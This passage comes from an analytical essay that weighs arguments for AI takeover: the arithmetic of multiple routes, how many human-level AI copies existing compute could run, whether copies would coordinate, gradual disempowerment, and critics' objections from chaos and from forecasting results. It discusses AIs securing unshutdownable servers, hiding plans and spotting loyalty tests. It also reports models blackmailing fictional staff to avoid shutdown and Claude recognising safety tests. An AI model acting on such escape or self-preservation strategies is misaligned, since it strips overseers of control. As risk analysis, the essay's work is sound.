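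Critics can also make mistakes with long chains. Multiplying the shares of people who believed in each of Mowshowitz's ten steps gives a far lower figure than the 34% who favoured the AI overall. But as he noted, the doubts mostly overlapped, with roughly the same 30% of respondents thinking each of the later steps would fail. Someone who has watched the AI get rich, hire many helpers and defeat its rivals should usually be more confident that it can manage the next step. Multiplying is correct only if each figure already takes the earlier successes into account.

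### The arithmetic

The disjunctive argument has the same difficulty in reverse, because it tends to treat failures as independent when they may not be. Some illustrative figures show how much this matters, though nobody has measured the real ones.

Suppose a superintelligence has five routes, each with a 30% chance of success. Suppose also that the routes are independent, meaning that the failure of one tells you nothing about the others. Each fails with probability 0.7, so the chance that at least one succeeds is

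1 − 0.7^5 = 1 − 0.17 = 0.83

If a system has five independent routes to its goal, each with a 30% chance of success, then each route would probably fail, but the chance that at least one works is 83%. Ruling out one route entirely would reduce this only to 76%. This is the disjunctive argument in its strongest form, and it explains why its supporters are unimpressed by objections to single routes.

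Now suppose that every route needs the same thing, such as a supply of computer chips, and that the system has a 40% chance of getting it. This is a shared prerequisite. If each route has a 30% chance once the system has the chips, the total is

0.4 × 0.83 = 0.33

This comparison also makes each route weaker, since a route that needs the chips and then has a 30% chance succeeds only 12% of the time overall. To correct for this, suppose each route keeps its 30% chance overall, which means that it succeeds 75% of the time when the chips are available. The chance that at least one route succeeds is then 0.4 × (1 − 0.25^5), or just under 40%. This is still less than half the original total, because the routes now tend to fail together.

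Both calculations let the system try every route whatever happens to the others. In practice, a failed fraud might lead the police to the computers it was running on. Suppose the system tries its routes one after another, with no shared prerequisite, and each failure has a 50% chance of ending the attempts. Its first try succeeds with probability 0.3. It gets a second try only if the first fails and it survives the failure, which has probability 0.7 × 0.5, or 0.35. It gets a third with probability 0.35^2, and so on. The total is

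0.3 × (1 + 0.35 + 0.35^2 + 0.35^3 + 0.35^4) = 0.46

The number of routes matters much less in some of these cases than in others, as doubling it shows.

| Assumption | Five routes | Ten routes |
|---|---|---|
| Routes are independent | 83% | 97% |
| All share a prerequisite with a 40% chance | 33% | 39% |
| Each failure has a 50% chance of ending the attempts | 46% | 46% |
| Shared prerequisite and costly failures | 18% | 18% |

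If failures often get the system stopped, five extra routes raise the total chance of success by less than one percentage point, because the system will probably have succeeded or been stopped before it gets to them. Raising each route's chance of success from 30% to 60% helps much more, lifting the total in the third row from 46% to 75%.

A fair objection is that a superintelligence would instead choose its best route, prepare quietly and wait until its chances were far above 30%. The calculation also ignores that one route can help another, as when stolen money pays for better hacking. But the system might not be free to wait. Sotala describes AIs that act early despite poor odds, because a rival AI could move first and leave them with worse ones. Such AIs might do catastrophic damage even if people eventually contained them.

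The AI's overall chance of success is also lower because it needs a route from each of Sotala's two lists. If it has five independent ways of becoming capable enough and five of getting free, each with a 30% chance of working, it has an 83% chance of succeeding on either list alone but only a 69% chance of succeeding on both.

### What all the routes might need

The argument therefore depends heavily on whether the routes have prerequisites in common. There are at least three candidates.

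Every route needs computing hardware and electricity, since a system that isn't running can't persuade anyone or buy anything. At first these might be easy to get, because people build and maintain data centres for their own reasons. They become harder to secure when the system's plan harms the people who do the maintenance. In Yudkowsky and Soares's story, the AI Sable doesn't kill everyone at the start, because the power would fail and nobody would look after the data centres.

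Chips and power stations are also large physical things that people can find and switch off. Mowshowitz doubts that this would help for long, because once copies of the system were running on computers all over the world, there would be no central machine to shut down. If he is right, the system's need for chips and power protects people best before it has spread.

Mowshowitz thinks a hostile system would not have to keep its plans secret, though many people assume that everyone would unite against it if they knew. He expects that some people would demand a shutdown while others insisted there was nothing to worry about, and that many companies would be making money from the system by then. In Sotala's gradual takeover scenario, people know that letting AIs run things is risky, but the AIs bring in profits and society has come to depend on them.

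Theft and sabotage usually depend on secrecy, at least until the damage is done. A voluntary handover could happen openly, though the AI would probably need to hide its goals. So only some routes seem to require secrecy, and better monitoring would block those without affecting the rest.

The system would also need physical work done, such as repairing the generators and carrying the boxes. It could hire people, persuade them or use robots, and later sections cover how far each method would get it. But hiring and persuasion both depend on people being willing to cooperate. If the public learned what the work was for and refused to do it, both would fail at once, leaving the system with robots and whoever it could coerce.

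Mowshowitz would add a fourth step, preventing rival superintelligences, because a rival could fight back. He considers this the step his plan really depends on, and his followers' doubts about it seem reasonable to him.

To weaken the disjunctive argument, a critic has to find something that every route requires and that the system would have real trouble getting. A shared requirement is no obstacle if it is easy to meet, just as burglars' need for air does not prevent burglaries.

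### How much the number of routes establishes

Because there are many routes, blocking one isn't enough. It may not even help, because a measure against one danger can increase another. *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026) gives the example of restricting the most advanced AI to governments and other trusted parties. This guards against some scenarios but makes a dangerous concentration of power more likely, while distributing AI widely has the opposite effect. In Sotala's terms, the restriction would make a system harder to steal but might leave a few powerful institutions all relying on the same adviser.

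Having many routes makes success much more likely only when the routes are individually uncertain, fail for different reasons and can still be tried after another fails. If the five routes always succeeded or failed together, the chance that at least one worked would be 30%, the same as for a single route. If one route were nearly certain to work, the others would add little.

The same test applies to arguments that count advantages instead of routes. *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (2023), from Yudkowsky and Soares's institute, MIRI, argues that an AI able to do science and engineering would have many advantages over people, such as speed or mathematical ability, that "individually suffice" for it to outperform them quickly. These are all advantages in thinking, so each would be worth less if slow experiments or uncooperative people limited what any amount of thinking could achieve.

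According to the disjunctive argument, a forecaster can leave open whether a superintelligence would use fraud, flattery or force, and this is correct. But the forecaster still has to know what all these routes require, how hard that would be to get, and what would happen to the system if its first attempt failed.

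## How AIs no smarter than people could prevail by number

An AI might prevail without being a superintelligence if there were enough copies of it. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, made this argument in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a 2022 post on his blog Cold Takes. He thinks AIs with roughly human abilities could come to outnumber people and control more resources than people do. If those AIs worked together against us, he argues, they could kill, enslave or forcibly contain everyone.

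The argument that AIs could prevail by number doesn't depend on extra intelligence achieving much in the world, which many people doubt. In *Holden Karnofsky on how AIs might take over* (Wiblin and Harris, 2023), Karnofsky advises anyone sceptical of superintelligence to forget about it and assume that no AI will ever be smarter than a human. He does assume that the AIs are as capable as the most capable humans, so he has in mind a vast number of excellent scientists, programmers and financial traders rather than average people.

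### From one AI to several hundred million

Karnofsky supposes that around 2036 someone trains an AI that can do anything a person could do working remotely from a computer. Training such a system takes far more computing than running it, so once training ends, the developer can use the same computers to run many copies.

The unit here is the FLOP, a single arithmetic operation such as an addition or a multiplication. If the developer spends as much computing on running copies as it spent on training, then

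copies running for a year = training compute / (compute per copy per second × seconds in a year)

Karnofsky assumes 10^30 FLOP for training and 10^14 FLOP per second for running each copy, drawing on a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra. A year has about 3.15 × 10^7 seconds, so the computation used for training could run about 317 million copies for a year. That is over 100 times the personnel of the US armed forces and equal to about 6% of the world's working-age population. Each copy could also work all 8,760 hours of the year, while a full-time employee works about 2,000.

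He thinks the number of copies could quickly grow from there to billions, because they could earn money to rent more computers and do research on running themselves more cheaply.

Karnofsky imagines a huge and fast-growing population of skilled humans on another planet who are trying to bring down our civilisation using only the internet. He argues that we should worry about AIs without bodies for the same reason we should worry about these people. I think the comparison counts against the idea that AIs would need bodies to be dangerous, but it leaves out a large difference. We couldn't switch off the people on the other planet, whereas the AIs would run on machines in buildings that people own.

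Karnofsky accepts that this would make things harder for the AIs, and says they would need a "headquarters", meaning servers that nobody hostile to them could shut down. Human allies might rent servers for them, or the AIs might exploit security holes in a company's servers and make it look as if they were all working for the company. Running fewer AIs wouldn't necessarily help either. If people used only a small share of the world's computers for human-level AI, an escaped copy would find many other computers to hack or rent, with little competition for them.

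### Redoing the sum with today's figures

The largest training run with a published estimate is that of xAI's Grok 4, which Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks computing, puts at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. For the computing that each copy needs, take 10^15 FLOP per second, a common rough estimate for the human brain and ten times Karnofsky's figure. The sum is then

5 × 10^26 / (10^15 × 3.15 × 10^7) ≈ 16,000 copies

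This is 20,000 times smaller than Karnofsky's answer. The training run accounts for a factor of 2,000 and the compute needed to run each copy for a factor of 10.

The first factor depends mostly on the date. The computing used in the largest training runs has been growing four- or fivefold a year, and at that rate it would grow 2,000-fold in about five years. *Counting AGIs*, a forum post that estimates how many human-level AIs could run at first, expects power shortages to slow this growth from 2030, but still projects training runs of 2.6 × 10^30 FLOP in 2036, more than Karnofsky assumed for that year. Grok 4 may already be out of date. *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, another forum post, guesses that some 2026 models used 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP, which would give about 41,000 copies.

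How much computing power each copy would need is much less certain, because nobody has built an AI that can do everything a remote worker does. The brain figure is a guess at what such an AI would need. Today's language models use far less. They produce text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and *Counting AGIs* describes researcher Tom Davidson's estimate that GPT-4 needs about 10^12 FLOP per token. He equates one person's output with ten tokens a second, so a copy of GPT-4 would need about 10^13 FLOP per second.

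| Training compute (FLOP) | Compute per copy (FLOP per second) | Copies running for a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10^30 | 10^14 | 317 million |
| 10^30 | 10^15 | 32 million |
| 5 × 10^26 | 10^13 | 1.6 million |
| 5 × 10^26 | 10^14 | 160,000 |
| 5 × 10^26 | 10^15 | 16,000 |

These figures measure a total amount of work, and more copies could run at once. If a training run lasted 100 days, the same computers could do that much computing every 100 days afterwards. They could therefore run about 58,000 copies at once instead of 16,000, if they ran copies as efficiently as they trained the model.

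### How many copies all the world's chips could run

Counting only the chips used in a single training run may also underestimate how many copies could run. If copies could earn more than they cost to run, people would want to run them on nearly every suitable chip, whoever owned it.

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the AI chips operating at the end of 2025 were equivalent to 12 to 16 million H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip. Based on the rating in AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, an H100 can do about 2 × 10^15 low-precision operations a second. If each copy of an AI needs 10^15 operations a second, one H100 could in theory run two copies, and 16 million H100s could run 32 million.

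In practice, chips generating text spend much of their time waiting for data. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy* assumes they run at 5–30% of their peak speed. That reduces the world total to between 1.6 and 9.6 million copies, or ten times as many if each copy needs as little compute as Karnofsky assumes.

Epoch's own estimate in that post divides the number of tokens OpenAI's systems could produce in a day, about 19 trillion, by the number needed to do a person's daily work, so it doesn't require a guess about brains. If a GPT-5 token is worth as much as a token of human thought, this gives about 80 million workers. But GPT-5 typically uses 100,000 to a million tokens on software tasks that take a person an hour, which gives between 2.4 and 24 million. Epoch combines the two methods to estimate 7 million, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to about 300 million. Dividing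 OpenAI's computing power by the brain figure gives only about 100,000.

The estimates differ by a factor of about 70 because the methods count different things. Epoch's 7 million "digital workers" do only the tasks that AIs could already do in 2025, and Epoch says they couldn't replace 7 million employees. It's unclear whether an AI that could do the rest of the job would need much more computing for each hour of work.

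The same uncertainty affects the world total. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming* estimates that the chips it counts could have produced between 500 million and 20 billion tokens a second at the end of 2025, using a model like Kimi K2.6. At ten tokens a second per person, that would match the output of 50 million to 2 billion people. Based on GPT-5's token use on the software tasks, the range would be 2 million to 700 million people. The low end is probably closer for AI agents, since each token takes more computation when a model has to process a long history.

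If human-level AI had existed at the end of 2025, there would probably have been fewer copies of it than the world's roughly five billion people of working age, perhaps hundreds of times fewer. That gap might have closed soon. Epoch AI says the world's stock of AI computing is roughly tripling each year, and at that rate ten million copies would become five billion in about six years. The number of copies each chip can run is also rising. According to Epoch's *Data Insights*, the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while raw computing grew 2.6-fold. But spending on AI chips and data centres is already approaching a trillion dollars a year, and Epoch sees no guarantee that it will keep growing quickly after 2026.

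The copies also wouldn't need to outnumber people to matter. Epoch puts the staff of the leading AI companies at around 10,000, so even 16,000 good researchers who never slept could change the pace of AI research, though they couldn't run the world's power stations or fight its armies. But in practice most copies would have jobs. Any time they spent plotting would be taken from that work, so they could divert only as much as they could without their owners noticing.

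### The country of geniuses

In his 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, describes "powerful AI" that combines numbers with ability and speed. It would be smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields and able to do anything a person can do through a computer, for days or weeks at a time. Its developer could run millions of copies, each working at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. Amodei calls this a "country of geniuses in a datacenter".

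He then asks what a national security adviser should think if a real country of 50 million such people appeared in about 2027 and could take ten mental steps for each one of ours. He thinks the country would have a fairly good chance of taking over the world if it chose to. He uses the figure of 50 million to make the comparison concrete and doesn't calculate it.

This is a stronger assumption than Karnofsky's. A sceptic might accept that 50 million people could be a serious military threat and still ask how much of the danger comes from their being geniuses. The speed also helps less than it seems to, as with Vinge's prisoner, because the AI may have to wait for the physical world or for other software, as Amodei notes.

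Karnofsky's version would matter most if AI stayed near human level for a while. *Counting AGIs* gives several reasons why it might, including a government pause, a war over Taiwan that cut off chip supplies, and a technical plateau. If superintelligence arrived within months of the first human-level AI, the size of the initial AI population would matter mainly for helping to produce the superintelligence.

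### Would the copies act together?

Karnofsky assumes that the copies would coordinate. He asks what would happen if, "for some weird reason", people kept building AIs that work together to overthrow humanity. Cold Takes offers little detail on how the AIs would coordinate, beyond that they could email each other.

The copies would have to want the same outcome, trust each other to act, and keep the plan from people until it was too late to stop it, all of which is harder than sending messages. Every plan that relies on numbers has these requirements. Three hundred million copies with different aims wouldn't be one side in a conflict, and some of them might side with people.

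The best reason to expect coordination is that copies of a model come from the same training, so if one has a goal that conflicts with ours, the others may well have it too. Amodei argues that this could apply even across companies, because their similar training methods could fail in similar ways and there may be only a few underlying models. He therefore doubts that different AIs would keep each other in check. When Anthropic's researchers told its model Claude in an experiment that it was going to be shut down, it sometimes blackmailed the fictional employees responsible, and models from the other major developers often did the same. This gives his argument some support, since it suggests that models from different companies can misbehave in the same way. But each model acted alone, so the experiment is little evidence of whether they would trust one another.

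Copies of an AI can have the same kind of goal and still conflict. If two copies each want to keep themselves running and only one server is left, they have a conflict, just as two equally selfish people would. Copies also have different experiences and may get further training for different jobs. Amodei himself says that models can behave quite differently in different circumstances, which seems to me to weaken the case that a whole population would turn against people at once.

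Large numbers also make secrets harder to keep. Suppose each copy that learns of a plot has a one-in-a-million chance of reporting it, independently of the others. With 16,000 copies, the chance that nobody reports it is about 98%. With a million it is 37%, and with 300 million it is practically zero. These figures depend heavily on the assumption of independence. If every copy reasons the same way, they might all stay silent or all report it. The plotters could tell only a few copies, but then they couldn't count on the rest for help.

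People could test copies of an AI for disloyalty by sending them fake invitations to join a plot. This would work less well if the copies could spot the fakes. Amodei reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognised some of Anthropic's safety tests as tests.

Karnofsky compares the AIs to revolutionaries, who mostly behave themselves, avoid isolated attacks that would fail, and join in quickly once they see a real chance of winning. He expects some AIs to get caught stealing or lying before then, but he doesn't expect the world to give up AI as a result. Would-be revolutionaries often wait for each other, though, because whoever moves first takes the greatest risk. Copies of one model might coordinate more easily than people do, since each could guess what the others would decide from what it would decide itself. That only works if they have similar information about when to move.

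Karnofsky doesn't think AIs must end up on the same side. Wiblin and Harris report that he has also described a more hopeful scenario, in which safe AIs outnumber dangerous ones and keep them in check, much as law-abiding people do with criminals. The sum above is the same in both scenarios, so we can't use it to judge which is more likely.

### Handing over control because it pays

AIs could also gain control slowly, without plotting to do so. In *What failure looks like* (2019), the AI researcher Paul Christiano describes a gradual handover like Sotala's. Part of the problem, he argues, is that it is easier to train AIs to achieve what people can measure than what they want. An AI that runs a police force might reduce the number of reported crimes without preventing any. Profits and satisfaction scores could keep rising while people understood less and less of what was happening. Christiano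 also describes a more violent outcome, in which some AIs have come to seek influence for its own sake, and many of them fail people at once during a crisis such as a war.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that people could lose control even if no AI ever sought power. Companies, governments and cultures serve human interests partly because they need people. Firms need workers and customers, and states need taxpayers and soldiers. If AIs could fill these roles, institutions would have less reason to serve people's interests. Voters might turn to the state for protection from the economy, but by then the state might depend on AI companies for revenue and advice.

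There is already a financial incentive to hand work to AI. Epoch estimated in 2025 that an hour's debugging by a software engineer cost $50 to $100, and that GPT-5 could do the same task for $1 to $10. Amodei says that some of the strongest engineers he has met now hand almost all their coding to AI. They still have control, because they can reject the result. People lose control only when nobody can check the work, or when rejecting it would mean too great a loss.

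One objection is that a slow process gives people time to stop it. Owners could replace AIs that no longer served them, and governments could require that people make certain decisions. Kulveit and colleagues would reply that any firm or country that held back would lose ground to those that didn't. This is plausible for firms in a competitive market, but governments sometimes restrict profitable activities, and a restriction that covers all competitors doesn't put any of them at a disadvantage. A second objection is that the power might go to the AIs' owners, which would be bad for everyone else but leave some humans in charge.

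The gradual version doesn't need the hardest assumption in Karnofsky's argument, that the AIs would trust each other and keep a secret. But it also supports a different conclusion, because if people lose control to thousands of separate systems, each pursuing a sales target or a crime figure, the result might be a disaster for people that no AI was trying to cause.

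## The objection that intelligence is not power

The arguments from chess, the number of routes and the number of copies all end with AIs turning ability into control. Critics doubt that this would happen so readily. The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor give the best-known version of this objection in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They call AI "normal" because they see it as a technology like electricity or the internet, which may transform society, but over decades and as a tool that people can keep under control.

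### Where human power comes from

Narayanan and Kapoor say that power matters more than intelligence for judging what AI will do. People today differ little in body or brain from their distant ancestors, but their knowledge, tools and technology let them alter the planet's climate. In *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman similarly say that Newton had an advantage over Archimedes because he lived later and could build on more of other people's work, not because he was cleverer.

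This objection is a good reply to Bostrom's comparison between humans and gorillas. If brains alone gave people their power, our ancestors would have had as much of it as we do. *AI Is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, asks where the technology came from, if not from intelligence. The two sides are explaining different gaps in power. Better brains help explain why humans have technology and gorillas don't, while accumulated technology explains why modern humans can do more than ancient ones. An AI trained on human writing would start with much of humanity's accumulated knowledge, but it would have to get factories, bank accounts and legal standing from the people who have them now.

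Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI capabilities will probably keep increasing indefinitely. They describe the feared disaster as happening in two steps, with growing capability giving AI systems power and that power leading to a loss of human control. People who fear superintelligence tend to think nobody could stop a capable enough system from gaining power, so they concentrate on giving it good goals. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather stop it from gaining power, for example by auditing it and giving it only the access its job requires. A firm could let an AI draft its contracts without giving it the authority to sign them, even if it drafts them better than any lawyer.

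They also object to comparing an AI with unaided people. They see no useful sense in which AI is more intelligent than people who have AI to help them, since people can use other intelligences as tools. Machines beat us at chess, they say, because chess rewards fast calculation, and few real-world tasks do. When a task needs superhuman speed, as in controlling a nuclear reactor, engineers automate the part that needs it and people keep control of the whole.

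*AI Is Not Normal Technology* objects that this is true by definition, because any improvement in AI counts as an improvement in "people with AI". It also cites chess. After losing to Deep Blue in 1997, Kasparov promoted "centaur" chess, played by teams of a person and a computer, and he argued until at least 2017 that such teams beat the strongest computers. The paper says that the human had stopped adding anything by about 2013. Speed doesn't explain every such case. Predicting the shapes of proteins doesn't have to be done quickly, but people got stuck at about 40% accuracy and DeepMind's AlphaFold reached about 90%.

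The comparison with people who use AI is right when the AI does what they want and they can tell good advice from bad. Biologists who use AlphaFold meet both conditions, since they can test a predicted protein shape in the laboratory. But this dispute is about cases where at least some AIs have goals that conflict with ours. A general isn't stronger for having a brilliant adviser who secretly works for the other side. So the comparison supports the critics only if people have other AIs they can trust, and a later section discusses how much those would help.

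Narayanan and Kapoor also claim that some tasks have a ceiling close to human performance. Nobody can reliably call more than half of fair coin tosses correctly, so a genius has no advantage over a child. They call error that no skill can remove "irreducible error", and think it is large in forecasting and persuasion. They predict that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly if the people work in teams and have simple automated tools. They make the same prediction about persuading people to act against their own interests, which is tested in the section on persuasion.

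Narayanan and Kapoor's essay describes what they consider the median outcome for a world with AI far more advanced than today's. They say they don't know what would come after that, and they leave out military AI. Someone could accept the whole essay as a forecast for the next few decades and still worry about what a superintelligence could do later.

### Long-range plans in a noisy world

Barak and Edelman start from more generous assumptions. They suppose that someone builds an AI far better than people in many fields, and that it may have long-term goals. They expect AI to surpass people at hacking, software engineering and at least parts of scientific discovery. But they deny that it would have much advantage over people in the long-range strategy that taking over the world seems to require.

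Barak and Edelman divide work by how soon anyone can judge the result. Engineers can check a bridge design or a piece of software soon after it is produced, but nobody knows whether a company's ten-year plan is good until years later. They then imagine two competing firms, one with a human chief executive and AI engineers and advisers, and the other made up entirely of AIs. They expect the AI engineers to be worth a great deal and the AI chief executive to be worth little more than the human one.

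Errors in a long plan build up. A chess program may sacrifice its queen after working out an answer to every reply, which it can do because the rules never change and nothing unexpected can happen on the board. In business or politics, a plan with that many branches would go wrong at the first unexpected event. A company's directors would also have to follow the AI's strategy blindly for years, since the only full explanation would be an enormous tree of moves and countermoves.

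Their evidence about people comes from the Swedish army's entrance tests. Men who became chief executives of firms with at least 250 employees had scored 0.85 standard deviations above average, while those who became doctors had scored about 1.2 above. The executives earned three times as much as the doctors. Barak and Edelman argue that if leadership depended mainly on processing information quickly, leaders would come from the top 0.1% of scorers, about three standard deviations above average.

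This shows that leadership also depends on things like ambition, connections and luck, but not that intelligence stops helping. Average scores rose with firm size, from 0.4 at the smallest firms to 0.85 at the largest. All the scores also lie within the human range, so we can infer little from them about a mind far outside it.

Barak and Edelman also doubt that long-range planning is easy to train. In reinforcement learning, a system tries sequences of actions and learns from the reward at the end. If each action has a 1% chance of leading to a dead end, a sequence of 100 actions reaches the reward 37% of the time, but a sequence of 1,000 reaches it only about once in 23,000 attempts, which leaves the system almost nothing to learn from. Developers can reduce this problem by rewarding intermediate steps. The essay appeared when GPT-3 was still a leading model, and the length of task that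 AI agents can finish has grown quickly since then. But these tasks take people hours or days, not years, and developers can check the results of most of them.

A reader of the essay objected that an AI needs only one long-range plan that people can't match, so Barak and Edelman must show that no such plan exists. That asks too much, since they claim only that such plans are unlikely to give a large advantage. Another reader doubted their division of jobs, because scientists, too, sometimes depend on plans that nobody can judge for years. The mathematician Richard Hamilton had an outline for proving the Poincaré conjecture long before anyone knew whether it would work, and Grigori Perelman eventually turned it into a proof.

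### How far ahead anyone can see

The mathematics of chaos gives the argument about noise its most exact form. In a chaotic system, small errors grow exponentially. If a forecaster's measurement of the present is wrong by *e*₀, the forecast for time *t* is wrong by about

*e*(*t*) = *e*₀ × exp(λ*t*)

where λ, called the Lyapunov exponent, is the rate at which errors grow. A forecast stops being useful when the error reaches some tolerance Δ. Setting *e*(*t*) equal to Δ and solving for *t* gives the prediction horizon:

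*T* = (1/λ) × ln(Δ/*e*₀)

Errors double every (ln 2)/λ units of time. Since 2^10 is 1,024, making the first measurement a thousand times more accurate adds only about ten doubling times to the prediction horizon. If errors double every two days, that adds about twenty days, and a millionfold improvement adds about forty.

*Limits of the Technological Singularity* (2020), a conference paper, illustrates this with one of the simplest chaotic equations. Each second, the equation squares the current number and subtracts 1.9 to get the next. If the number is an object's position in metres and the first measurement is wrong by one ten-billionth of a metre, the prediction fails after 49 seconds. Measuring a million times more accurately extends this to 74 seconds. The formula gives about twenty doublings of the error in those extra 25 seconds, or one every 1.25 seconds. Even measuring to the Planck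 length, which the paper treats as the smallest length physics allows, would extend the original 49 seconds only about threefold.

Real weather is harder to predict than the formula implies. Heninger and Johnson (2023), in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, say that after about ten days the best simulations do worse than consulting past weather for that place and date. The formula assumes that errors of all sizes grow at the same rate, but in the atmosphere the smallest errors grow fastest, so each improvement in measurement extends the forecast by less than the one before. *Limits of the Technological Singularity* cites researchers who conclude that nobody will ever forecast local weather more than 15 or 16 days ahead, however good their instruments.

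Some features of a chaotic system can still be predicted. Nobody can say whether it will rain in London on a particular day next July, but July will almost certainly be warmer than January. Heninger and Johnson note that the statistics of simple chaotic systems are often predictable even when their exact behaviour isn't, and that a superintelligence might find patterns that people have missed. In more complicated systems, the statistics can also change unpredictably.

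It is much less clear that the formula applies to politics or war. Barak and Edelman say they don't mean that these are chaotic in the full mathematical sense, and nobody has measured λ for an election. There is some evidence that skill extends the forecasting horizon a long way in human affairs. The Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026) describes a 2015 study by the psychologist Barbara Mellers and colleagues of "superforecasters", the best performers in forecasting tournaments. They could tell which events would happen 300 days ahead as reliably as ordinary forecasters could at 60 days. This fivefold gap suggests that ordinary human performance, at least, isn't close to a ceiling.

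*Limits of the Technological Singularity* concludes that superintelligent machines may be only marginally better than people at planning, but its chess experiment suggests that a small margin can matter a lot in a contest. Once Stockfish had examined about half a million positions, doubling its search changed its choice of move only 5% of the time. The paper adds that a player who finds a better move 5% of the time, and never a worse one, would win 60–70% of games. By the Elo formula, that is an advantage of roughly 70 to 150 rating points, and several such advantages would add up to a large one. The paper also says that in share trading, a machine that sees five seconds further ahead than its competitors can dominate the market.

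### Steering without a forecast

The main reply to the argument from chaos is that an agent who can keep acting doesn't need to see far ahead. A commenter on *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* says that people handle the weather partly by forecasting it but mostly by preparing for whatever comes. Similarly, a good pinball player keeps the ball within reach of the flippers and away from the parts of the table where the ball's path is hardest to predict.

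Staying on course through frequent corrections is much easier than forecasting far ahead. Suppose that errors double every two days, and that once a day an agent measures how far things have drifted from its plan and corrects part of the drift. Between corrections, the drift grows by a factor of 2^(1/2), or about 1.41. If each correction removes more than about 29% of it, the drift shrinks over time, and the agent can stay on course indefinitely without forecasting more than a day ahead. If the agent can act only every ten days, the drift grows 32-fold between corrections, and each correction has to remove about 97% of it.

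Frequent access therefore matters more here than foresight. This answers the claim that chaos would defeat any long-term plan, but it also supports Narayanan and Kapoor's view, because access is a form of power.

Other commenters point out that a superintelligence wouldn't be the only one trying to steer events. Much less intelligent people can cancel its influence if they notice the drift and correct it more often than the AI can push. And if the AI loses its connection to a chaotic system, the system soon stops following its plan. One commenter thinks chaos could still favour the AI, because a tiny push at the right moment can have enormous effects later. But choosing the right push requires very precise knowledge of the system, and anyone else's pushes would spoil the calculation.

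An agent can also choose plans that don't depend on what it can't predict. A farmer who doesn't know when it will rain can build a reservoir. A commenter suggests that a sensible user would ask a superintelligence for plans like this instead of predictions of the unpredictable. An AI seeking control might similarly collect money, computers and allies that would be useful in most futures. The reply is strongest for such general preparations. It is weaker for a plan with a single critical moment, such as an attack that has to disable every defender at once, because the AI couldn't correct its mistakes afterwards.

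### How the forecasting prediction has fared

Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction about geopolitical forecasting is useful because evidence could prove it wrong. When they made it in 2025, trained people forecast much better than AI. The forecasting platform Metaculus runs tournaments in which a team of the best AI programs, or bots, answers the same questions as a team of its professional forecasters. A score of zero means the teams did equally well, and a negative score means the people did better. The results come from the forum post *AI forecasting in 2026* and from Wilson (2026), *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*.

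| Season | Bot team's score against the professionals | Clear win for the professionals? |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

The professionals' lead almost disappeared within a year. In February 2026, Metaculus (2026) had projected that AI would pass them by mid-2027. In the summer results, published on 1 December, the difference was so small that two equally good teams would produce one at least as large about 94% of the time. As individuals, four of the ten professionals still beat every bot, so the best bot finished ahead of the other six. (With 274 bots competing, the best one probably also had some luck.)

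ForecastBench, a test run by the Forecasting Research Institute, shows similar results. Forecasting tests often use the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't). ForecastBench now converts this to a scale on which guessing 50% every time earns 50% and perfect foresight earns 100%. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* reported in March 2026, soon after the change, that superforecasters led on every type of question. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the result.

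By July, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* had reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best system, from Cassi AI, ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast on questions taken from prediction markets. These questions often require judgement about one-off events, while the test's other questions mostly reward looking up data.

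Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objected that the comparison uses superforecasters' predictions from 2024, while the AIs keep improving. The institute acknowledges this and compensates for it with a statistical extrapolation that gets less reliable over time. It planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

A further problem with the market questions is that forecasters see the market's price before they answer. Dominus (2026), in *The copier line*, recalculated the scores in August. Of the forecasters with enough results to test, 442 did worse than the price they had been given and none reliably did better, so a program that copied the price would have matched or beaten nearly everyone. Cassi AI's system and the superforecasters' median came closest to the price. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) reports that an earlier system equalled superforecasters on ForecastBench but did worse than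 the market consensus on a harder set of market questions. Combining the system's forecasts with the consensus beat the consensus alone, so its forecasts contained information that the consensus lacked.

AIs have also begun to win open forecasting competitions. In September 2026, according to the Hindustan Times, an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, and others came second and fifth among hundreds of entrants. The rankings aren't a strict comparison of ability, because some entrants answer more questions or update their answers more often. The article also describes a developer of AI forecasters who turned $35 into $1.94 million on a prediction market in seven months. That is hard to explain by luck alone, but reporters hear about the most successful traders, and beating a thinly traded market is easier than beating a team of experts.

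Some people had expected faster progress. Ren and Khoja (2025), in *Predictions on AI (2026–2060)*, gave a 60% chance that AIs would meaningfully outperform most trained people at geopolitical forecasting by the end of November 2026, and said this would prove Narayanan and Kapoor wrong. On the best comparisons available, AIs have drawn level with the top human forecasters and haven't pulled clearly ahead. So Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction hasn't failed, but it looks far less safe than it did in 2025. de Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, is a skilled forecaster's account of changing his mind. A year earlier he had written that language models couldn't compete with the best people on social and political questions, and he now thinks they are close. (He works with an AI forecasting company.)

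If irreducible error limits accuracy to just above that of the best people, the bots' scores should level off near zero. If the limit is much higher, the scores should keep rising. The change from −1.25 to −0.26 is too small to distinguish these possibilities, but the next few seasons should be more informative.

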